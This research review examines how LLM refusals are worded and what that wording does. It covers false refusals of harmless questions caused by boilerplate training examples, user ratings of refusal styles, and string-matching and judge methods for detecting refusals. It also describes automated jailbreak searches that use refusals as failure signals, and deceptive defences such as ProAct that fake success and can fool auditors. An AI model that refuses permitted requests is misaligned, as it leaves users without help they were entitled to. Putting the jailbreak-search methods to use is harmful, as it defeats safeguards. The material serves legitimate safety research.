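Labunets proposes that stock phrases produce a concentrated mechanism, but the two could also occur together because the mechanism produces the phrases. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) changed the internal signal in Gemma 2 9B and checked whether its wording changed. The model normally refuses harmful requests in terms of danger and illegality. When asked for its hidden instructions, it more often uses phrases like "as a language model".

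Khindkar and Povarova gave a model ten requests for its hidden instructions while adding the direction associated with harmful requests to its activations. Words and phrases about harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, whereas adding random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the requests, but it now said that revealing its instructions could harm people. The form of a refusal can therefore change a great deal without changing the decision to refuse.

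The reverse intervention was much weaker. In refusals of harmful requests, adding the direction associated with questions about the model itself raised mentions of being a language model only from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The samples were small, and the list of harm-related phrases includes "I cannot provide", so part of the main effect was a shift towards a stock phrase. This suggests that the formulaic wording results partly from the harm direction.

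Other work also separates the decision to refuse from how the refusal is expressed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that steering along any of its 11 directions produces a similar balance of proper and false refusals. It attributes this to a core of internal features shared across categories of refusal, alongside other features that shape each category's style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise describes a common commitment to refuse, which the model then specifies by type of refusal. A model with this structure could word its refusals in many ways and still depend on one core.

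This is consistent with Labunets, whose claim is about training. The wording of the training examples may help form the refusal mechanism, which may then influence the wording of each reply. But the stage at which variety is introduced matters. Raising the sampling temperature changes the words but not the weights, so it cannot protect against an edit to the weights. Diversity terms in preference training might also come too late, since the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B was in place after SFT and barely changed afterwards. If varied wording makes refusals harder to remove, the best place for it is probably the SFT examples, where the share of examples that use the most common opening matters more than the number of alternatives.

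## What stock refusals do to users

More varied example refusals might also help people who never try to tamper with a model. A model that learns one set phrase for everything dangerous may use it on questions that only sound dangerous. Even when the model is right to refuse, the user may find a stock reply frustrating or useless. Training experiments give direct evidence on mistaken refusals, but users' reactions to stock replies are harder to measure.

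### Refusals of harmless questions

A model makes a false refusal when it declines a harmless request, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", which has nearly the same wording as a question about blowing up a house. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim tested whether boilerplate in the training examples makes false refusals more common.

Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. About 89% of the replies in the dataset the safety examples came from first decline and then give a reason. Kim and Kim used a larger model to separate the two parts, then trained on the refusal statement alone, the reason alone, or both. A reply with only a reason might open by warning that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous. It still withholds the instructions, without saying "I can't".

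They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. The judge model counted evasive or partial answers as refusals. The table shows the share of questions each model answered.

| Example refusals in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate statement, then reason | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Boilerplate statement only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
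| One of 15 new statements, then reason | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 55% | 51% | 54% |
| Reason, with the statement at the end | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |

Dropping the statement raised Llama's rate from 39% to 71%, and the other three models gained between 24 and 28 percentage points. The loss in safety was small. On four benchmarks that include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Llama complied with an average of 21% of harmful requests when trained on both parts and 20% when trained on reasons alone. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of plainly harmful requests, Llama's compliance rose from 2% to 6% and Mistral's from 0% to 6%. A second judge, GPT-5.1, found a smaller increase for Llama and none for Mistral.

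Length does not explain the gain. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, the replies were about as long as the bare statements, but Llama answered 74% of the XSTest questions, compared with 48% after training on statements. The pattern also held for models of about 70 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

Stock language in the reason also led Llama to answer fewer questions. Some versions of the examples named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), while others referred only to "this kind of behavior". Llama answered 80% of the XSTest questions after training on specific reasons and 66% after training on generic ones. It complied with slightly more harmful requests after training on the specific reasons, at 4% to 5% instead of 2% to 3%.

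These models had no preference training and far less safety training than commercial chatbots. The experiment therefore shows that boilerplate can cause false refusals, but not how many it causes in those chatbots.

### Why a fixed phrase might spread to harmless questions

Kim and Kim propose that the model ties the refusal phrase to alarming words. During training, much the same opening follows requests about killing, stealing and drugs. The model needs only a rough sign of danger to predict that opening, and the word "kill" is often enough. It has to use more of the request to predict a reason for refusing, because counterfeiting and a shooting call for different reasons.

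The models' first words fit this account. On harmful prompts, the entropy of Llama's first token averaged 0.04 after training on both parts, which means one token had nearly all the probability. After training on reasons alone, it averaged 1.11, about the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. On XSTest's harmless questions, the figures were 0.25 and 0.84.

The researchers also blanked out one word of a prompt at a time to see which words most affected this entropy. They inspected 79 XSTest questions by hand. For the model trained on both parts, the most influential words were risky-sounding in 48 questions, uninformative in 24 and meaningful in 7. For the model trained on reasons, they were meaningful in 78.

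In another test, Kim and Kim chose the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For one word at a time, they added the statement only to the 51 or so examples whose requests contained that word, then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. When they added the statement to the "shoot" examples, Llama answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. That rate stayed at 88% or higher when they added the statement to another word's examples. The effect was less specific for "money", where Llama's rate fell from 60% to 36% when they added the statement to the "money" examples, but also fell to 42% when they added it to those for any of the other four words.

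The best evidence that repetition itself does harm comes from the opening "Thank you for asking!", which refuses nothing and mentions no danger. In three of the four models, putting it before every reason in the safety data produced most of the false refusals that the boilerplate statement had produced. In Qwen, it produced about 40% of them. The models had presumably learned to treat the opening as the start of a refusal.

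If repetition is the problem, varying the refusal statement should help. Kim and Kim wrote 15 statements in different styles, including "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request" and "That's not something I can provide guidance on". These recovered about half of the lost answers in Llama and Mistral, about a fifth in Qwen and none in Gemma. Mistral also became less safe, complying with 10% of the requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, up from 1%. Dropping the statement worked better in all four models.

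This comparison may understate the value of variety, since the original statements were not all identical. One is a refusal to help with "inappropriate or illegal activities", and another is a refusal to give instructions for putting a fork in a microwave. The test therefore compared a loose template with a list of 15 sentences, each of which would still have appeared about 17 times in the training data. The comparison still suggests that rewording the statement is a weaker remedy for false refusals than making the model write about the request.

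### How people rate different refusals

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of refusal styles in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, with one study on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and another on requests that policy ruled out. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and rated them less useful, appropriate and relevant than other styles. They generally liked replies that diverted them to something else.

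Zheng and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings of individual replies. Each participant put two prepared questions to each of four simulated chatbots, imagining a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. Each chatbot answered one question fully and gave a refusal to the other, and each participant saw all four kinds of refusal once. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

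| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.5 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.4, about 60% less. This improvement over refusal was at least as large on the other scales. Adding a reason to a refusal improved transparency most and satisfaction much less, perhaps because the person still had no answer.

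The questions probably made refusals look worse than they would for dangerous requests. All 20 sounded innocent, such as how vaccines work or how to make fire without matches. A flat refusal of such a question looks like a mistake. General information may also be nearly all the person wanted, whereas it would be of little use to someone asking for working malware.

High ratings also don't mean a reply was right. Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a malicious motive, and the motive had little effect on their ratings overall. Partial-compliance replies were vague by design and never mentioned that anything was missing, yet people rated them far more transparent than a flat refusal and about as transparent as a refusal with a reason. A person who sees only the reply can't easily tell what it leaves out.

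### Hearing the same refusal again

These experiments compare what refusals contain, so they can't show how people react to reading the same phrase repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues even told GPT-4o to avoid templates when writing the replies. Someone who reads "I can't help with that" for the twentieth time may react differently from someone who rates it once.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing repetition in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people 18 questions with replies from an AI system. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals, and the other replies were half true and half false. Every refusal was worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". Some groups also saw a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. The refusals therefore concerned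 missing knowledge, not harm, and people may judge an admission of ignorance differently from a decision to withhold something.

The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often.

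Repetition may also explain the result. The study used only two reasons for refusing, so participants with two refusals saw each reason once, while those with four saw each one twice. "I found conflicting information" may sound like a template the second time. The experiment can't separate this effect from annoyance at the number of refusals, because no group received four refusals with four different reasons.

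Four near-identical refusals without a reason got about the same ratings as two. The ratings, 1.23 and 1.24, were so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly have fallen further, so this result doesn't show that repetition is harmless.

The dissatisfaction did not extend to the system as a whole, which all five groups rated similarly. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Training on such preferences could therefore teach a model to guess, much as training on the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected would reward help with malicious requests.

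Interviews provide a little evidence about longer use. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health conversations and interviewed 16 of them, six users and ten professionals. One user described learning to spot "boilerplate language" in soft refusals, which change the subject without openly declining. She said these replies feel gentler to newcomers, but for regular users they pollute the voice of something meant to support them. This is direct testimony about repeated wording, but it comes from one person.

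A proper test would keep the decision, the reason and the length of the refusals the same, and change only whether the wording repeats. It would need to run for days or weeks, since most people get few refusals in a single session.

### What users gain from a fixed phrase

The same user preferred hard refusals, such as "I can't help with that", because they are "easy to identify". When one appeared, she knew that something she had written had triggered the system. Like a standard error message, a familiar refusal is quick to read, and the user can then rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

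Users can't mistake a stock refusal for compliance, but newer styles of refusal can be less clear. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia. It reports that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly give replies that suggest some cooperation but don't do what the user asked. For example, a model may paraphrase a passage and leave out its demeaning language. A user who doesn't compare the reply with the original could take it for a faithful copy.

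A short fixed phrase also leaves no room for a lecture. *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Zappavigna, 2025) found that chatbot refusals tend to raise the moral stakes despite their contrite openings. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which usually gave no reason, seldom called a request wrong, while GPT-5 did so in more than half of its refusals. Someone who asked an innocent question may find a curt refusal easier to forgive than an accusation.

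Uniform wording also keeps the tone of refusals the same for everyone. A model that writes each refusal afresh could write warmly to one person and sternly to another who asked for the same thing, perhaps because of their dialect or spelling. Even with uniform wording, a model may refuse some people more often than others.

However, the same words can affect people differently. Some users Tang and colleagues interviewed resented stock advice that ignored their circumstances. One felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor after he said alcohol now made him tired. Another said suggestions to take a walk outside can distress disabled people. Even the woman who preferred hard refusals had felt ashamed when she first received one.

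She also praised a fixed phrase from Replika, a companion app: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." The phrase blames the system rather than the user. For her, at least, what the phrase implied mattered more than whether it was fixed. But if the app declines because of a policy, the phrase is misleading, and it would be more honest to say that the app doesn't discuss the topic.

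Putting the stock phrase at the end of a refusal could keep much of its clarity while reducing false refusals. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the share of harmless questions that the model answered rose by 10 to 24 percentage points when the boilerplate statement was moved from the start of the example replies to the end, and compliance with harmful requests hardly changed. With this order, the model explains the problem first and still states plainly that it will not help. The application could also display a standard notice beside the reply, so that the model never has to learn the phrase, but none of these studies tested this.

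### What developers now train for

Developers have moved towards more informative refusals. OpenAI once asked for one-sentence refusals but has since turned to safe completions. Yuan and colleagues, who describe the training behind this change, note that Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reports a preference for more helpful replies that stay within policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift in research on training, from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse and steers the model's internal activations towards a more constructive reply.

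OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches a model to choose among direct answers, safe completions and refusals with redirection. The model answers harmless requests directly. A safe completion gives general information but leaves out details that would help someone do harm. If even that would be unsafe, the model politely declines, gives a short reason and offers an alternative. It should also decline when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if they ask only for general information.

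Safe-completion training responds to a weakness like the one Kim and Kim found. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. One was worded like an engineering problem, and o3 answered it in full. The other sounded slightly more suspicious, and o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." o3's response depended on the wording, although the risk was the same. Safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead of relying on a guess about the user's intent.

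To test the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in the kind of safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had a model grade the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4. On malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised the average score by more than a point. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal a 1 and a reply with safety advice at least a 2.

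Human reviewers provide a better check. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, they compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers hadn't written the prompts, so their ratings don't show how the people who did would have felt about the replies.

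Yuan and colleagues did not measure how varied the refusals were. In their fireworks example, GPT-5's reply still opens "Sorry—I can't help with" before it addresses the particular request, discusses safety standards and offers other help. Kim and Kim trained four small models on refusals that gave a reason after a boilerplate opening. This did not generally reduce false refusals, and three of the models answered fewer harmless questions than after training on the opening alone. GPT-5 may avoid that problem because its training also rewards it for answering and it can reason about a request before it replies. But adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts did not help Kim and Kim's models, which had no training in reasoning about safety. Neither study tested whether a stock opening still causes false refusals in models with such training.

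## What predictable wording tells attackers and auditors

Stock phrases make refusals easy for a program to recognise. The program needs only a list of phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm sorry", and it counts any reply that contains one as a refusal. Researchers call this string matching. It gives developers and outside auditors a quick measure of how often a model refuses, but automated attackers, programs that try many versions of a harmful request, can also use it as a sign that an attempt has failed.

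String matching costs almost nothing, even at large scale. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases to label about 215,000 replies without paying for any calls to another model. The paper warns that such a list can miss unusual refusals and flag replies that contain a refusal phrase but still comply.

### Two error rates

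A list of refusal phrases containing "I can't", "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" misses refusals such as "That could put people in hospital, so let's look at safer options". It also flags answers such as "I'm sorry to hear about the break-in. Here is how to change the lock."

| | Contains a listed phrase | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Answers | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The list misses 12 of 40 refusals, a miss rate of 30%, and flags 6 of 60 answers, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The measured refusal rate is therefore 34%, while the true rate is 40%. An attacker's program that counted the 66 unflagged replies as successes would be wrong about 12 of them, or 18%.

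If the developer varies the wording so that 20 of the 40 refusals avoid the listed phrases, the reported refusal rate falls to 26%. An auditor might conclude that the model had become more permissive, although it still refuses the same requests. The measure also becomes less reliable for the attacker, because 20 of the program's 74 apparent successes, or 27%, are now refusals.

### Phrase lists against human labels

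The phrase list in the example classifies 82 of the 100 replies correctly. The list in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* did somewhat better, matching the human label on 90.0% of 401 replies to XSTest prompts. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, matched it on 96.3%. The test included only replies on which all three human annotators agreed, so it left out the hardest cases.

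The accuracy of string matching depends heavily on whether the models use stock phrases. Nguyen and colleagues defend the method as easy to reproduce, but note that it relies on a consistent template, which base models do not reliably follow. A phrase list would also miss refusals from the models that Kim and Kim trained on reasons alone in *Refuse without Refusal*, because those models explain the danger without saying that they decline.

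A phrase list is an even weaker measure of whether an attack succeeded. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), string matching agreed with the majority of three experts on only 56% of 300 replies, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each agreed on more than 90%. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. One dataset in that comparison has 330 replies and no explicit refusals, but human labellers counted only 73 replies as successful attacks, so a program that treated the absence of a refusal as success would be wrong about the other 257.

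False alarms can also far outnumber real refusals. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, re-examined 28,000 replies to harmless questions about images. Their old keyword list had flagged 7,532 as refusals, but a judge model put the true number at about 138. The list included the bare words "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical". One of the safety prompts under test told the models to consider whether a request was harmful or unethical, and many replies repeated those words before answering normally. The list therefore made this prompt appear to cause mass refusal.

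The estimate of 138 is rough. When the judge labelled 580 replies twice, its labels matched 95% of the time overall, but its agreement on which replies were refusals was only 18%. Even so, the keyword count could be right only if the judge had missed almost every refusal.

A list of refusal phrases can also miss refusals because of a single character. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked what help people should get, with some prompts describing Americans and others North Koreans. It refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Although the refusals were worded very uniformly, the original phrase list missed 20 of those about North Koreans because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, so the ratio appeared to be only 1.15.

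### What judge models recover

A capable judge model can recognise most refusals whatever their wording. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge sorted replies into help, deflection and outright refusal. Its agreement with two human reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.93, about the same as the reviewers' agreement with each other (0.88). Li and colleagues' judge also agreed closely with human coders on whether a reply complied.

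The judge does not need to be large, either. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a judge to detect refusals as part of a defence. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the smaller GPT-4.1 nano or the larger GPT-5 did not change how well the defence worked. An attacker could use a small judge as easily as a developer can, so varied wording would probably make an automated search require more computation without hiding which attempts failed. This is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues did not test attackers against reworded refusals.

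Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder than spotting a refusal. Of the six methods Mu compared, JADES did best on the 330 replies without explicit refusals, matching the human labels 95.2% of the time. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the reply answers them. JailbreakBench's simpler judge reached 85.5%, and more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures. Soft refusals therefore make the success signal least reliable for a program that uses a judge's single overall verdict.

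Judges also misclassify some refusals that include an explanation. In *SARSteer* (2025), people labelled 314 of 500 replies safe, but the judge wrongly called 43 of these unsafe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and then discussed the danger or suggested alternatives. A list of refusal phrases that included "I'm unable to assist" would probably have classified many of them correctly. The judge missed only three of the 186 unsafe replies, so its errors mostly made the models look more dangerous than they were.

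Some replies have no clear label. The three annotators in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* disagreed about roughly 11% of all the XSTest replies. One such reply began with a statement that the model could not give specific advice on bed bugs, followed by general information. A better judge cannot settle cases like this until the auditor decides what counts as a refusal.

Auditors also need to compare refusal counts across groups, because judging a single reply can't reveal a difference between groups. Kashif and colleagues ran refusals through seven tools for measuring bias, four of them judge models, and none identified the gap between Americans and North Koreans. One dictionary of hateful words appeared to detect it, but only because it lists "can", which the software extracted from "I can't". The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the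 bias scores of the replies that answer.

A developer could also detect refusals without relying on their wording. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. A developer could count these tokens, remove them before the reply reaches the user, and let the model word its refusals freely. Outside auditors would then depend on the developer for the tokens. The token can also be wrong, since training does not guarantee that a refusal follows a refusal token. Jain and colleagues still used a judge model to measure refusal rates.

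### Refusals as generic error messages

One argument for uniform refusals is that they give attackers less information, as vague login errors do. A "wrong password" message confirms that the account exists, so many sites display only that the username or password is incorrect. Similarly, "I can't help with that" does not reveal whether the topic, the level of detail or the user's stated purpose triggered the refusal. A refusal that includes the reason may show the user what to change.

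Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference between uniform and varied refusals. If a model refuses half of all attempts, always in the same words, each reply carries one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. If each refusal instead gives one of four equally likely reasons, the average rises to two bits. These figures measure only how much the replies vary, so they don't show how useful that variation is to an attacker.

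The comparison with login pages is limited because a password is secret, whereas developers publish much of their policy on what models should refuse. Someone who tries several versions of a request learns the model's limits from which ones it refuses, even if every refusal is worded the same way. A generic message also leaves honest users without the reason for the refusal, and they rated refusals that gave a reason as much more transparent.

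The argument for withholding reasons is so far untested. Li and colleagues suggest that the stated reason may influence whether users change their behaviour or just rephrase the request, but they did not test this. A direct test would compare how quickly people or programs get past the same model when its refusals give reasons and when they don't.

### Identifying the model behind a service

Since the openings of refusals differ by developer, they might reveal which model a service runs. Suppose a service is equally likely to run model X or model Y. X begins 60% of its refusals with "I'm sorry, but" and Y begins 10% that way. One refusal with this opening raises the probability of X to 86%, and a second raises it to 97% if the two refusals are independent. Real openings overlap more than this when there are many candidate models.

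The method in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) draws on 50 queries. Some probe a model's safety behaviour, while others ask about its training or test its abilities, so the method does not depend on refusals alone. As a defence, the researchers have another model reword each reply to remove stylistic clues while keeping its meaning.

Rewording only the refusals would probably not hide a model, because one-word answers are enough to identify one. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks for trivial answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages and compares how often each appears. *Forty Questions* (2026) also describes identifying models from one-word answers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns behind refusal, which stay stable in modified copies of a model. This method requires access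 to the model's weights but doesn't rely on stock phrases.

Identification is useful to auditors too. A company that pays for one model may receive another, and it normally has no technical way to check. Bruckner found a service sold as a proprietary flagship model whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. Uniform refusals might add a little evidence in such a check, but one-word answers are enough without them.

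### Replies meant to frustrate automated search

Instead of rewording the refusal, some defences replace it with a reply that gives an attacker little or false information. Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help automated attackers by clearly signalling when to try again. Among attacks that eventually got past an input filter, 12% succeeded on the first attempt and 80% had succeeded by the fourth. These figures show that retrying helps attackers, but not how much the refusals contributed.

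Their defence, ProAct, waits until the model refuses, then sends a harmless reply that makes the attack look successful, so that the attacker's program stops searching. They tested it on six models with four kinds of automated attack and four sets of harmful requests. On average it lowered attack success by 11 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, which was already fairly resistant, and by 61 points for Qwen2.5 7B. These results are evidence that a misleading reply can disrupt an automated search, but they do not show that varying honest refusals would do the same.

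In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a related system that gives suspected attackers vague, delaying or evasive replies to waste their time. They report that it reduced attack success by an average of 68.77% compared with other defences, in tests on older models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also report no effect on harmless queries, which the system is meant to answer normally, but this depends on its ability to distinguish them from attacks.

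The downside for honest users is less certain than the benefit. ProAct left two models' scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, exactly unchanged. But IFEval was unlikely to detect harm, because ProAct acts only after a refusal and the test's ordinary tasks give a model little reason to refuse. On harmless tasks, ProAct added an average of 374 input tokens and about 3 output tokens per request.

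The larger risk is to someone whose harmless question the model wrongly refuses. That person could receive a meaningless reply presented as the information they wanted, instead of a refusal they can recognise. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often this happens or how people react.

Deceptive replies could also mislead auditors. GPT-5 rated 100 of ProAct's replies from 1 to 5 for compliance with the harmful request. The average was 4.52, although the replies were designed to contain nothing harmful. An outside auditor using the same judge would conclude that the model complied with almost everything. The developer would have to disclose the defence, or switch it off for the audit, before anyone could measure how often the model really refuses.
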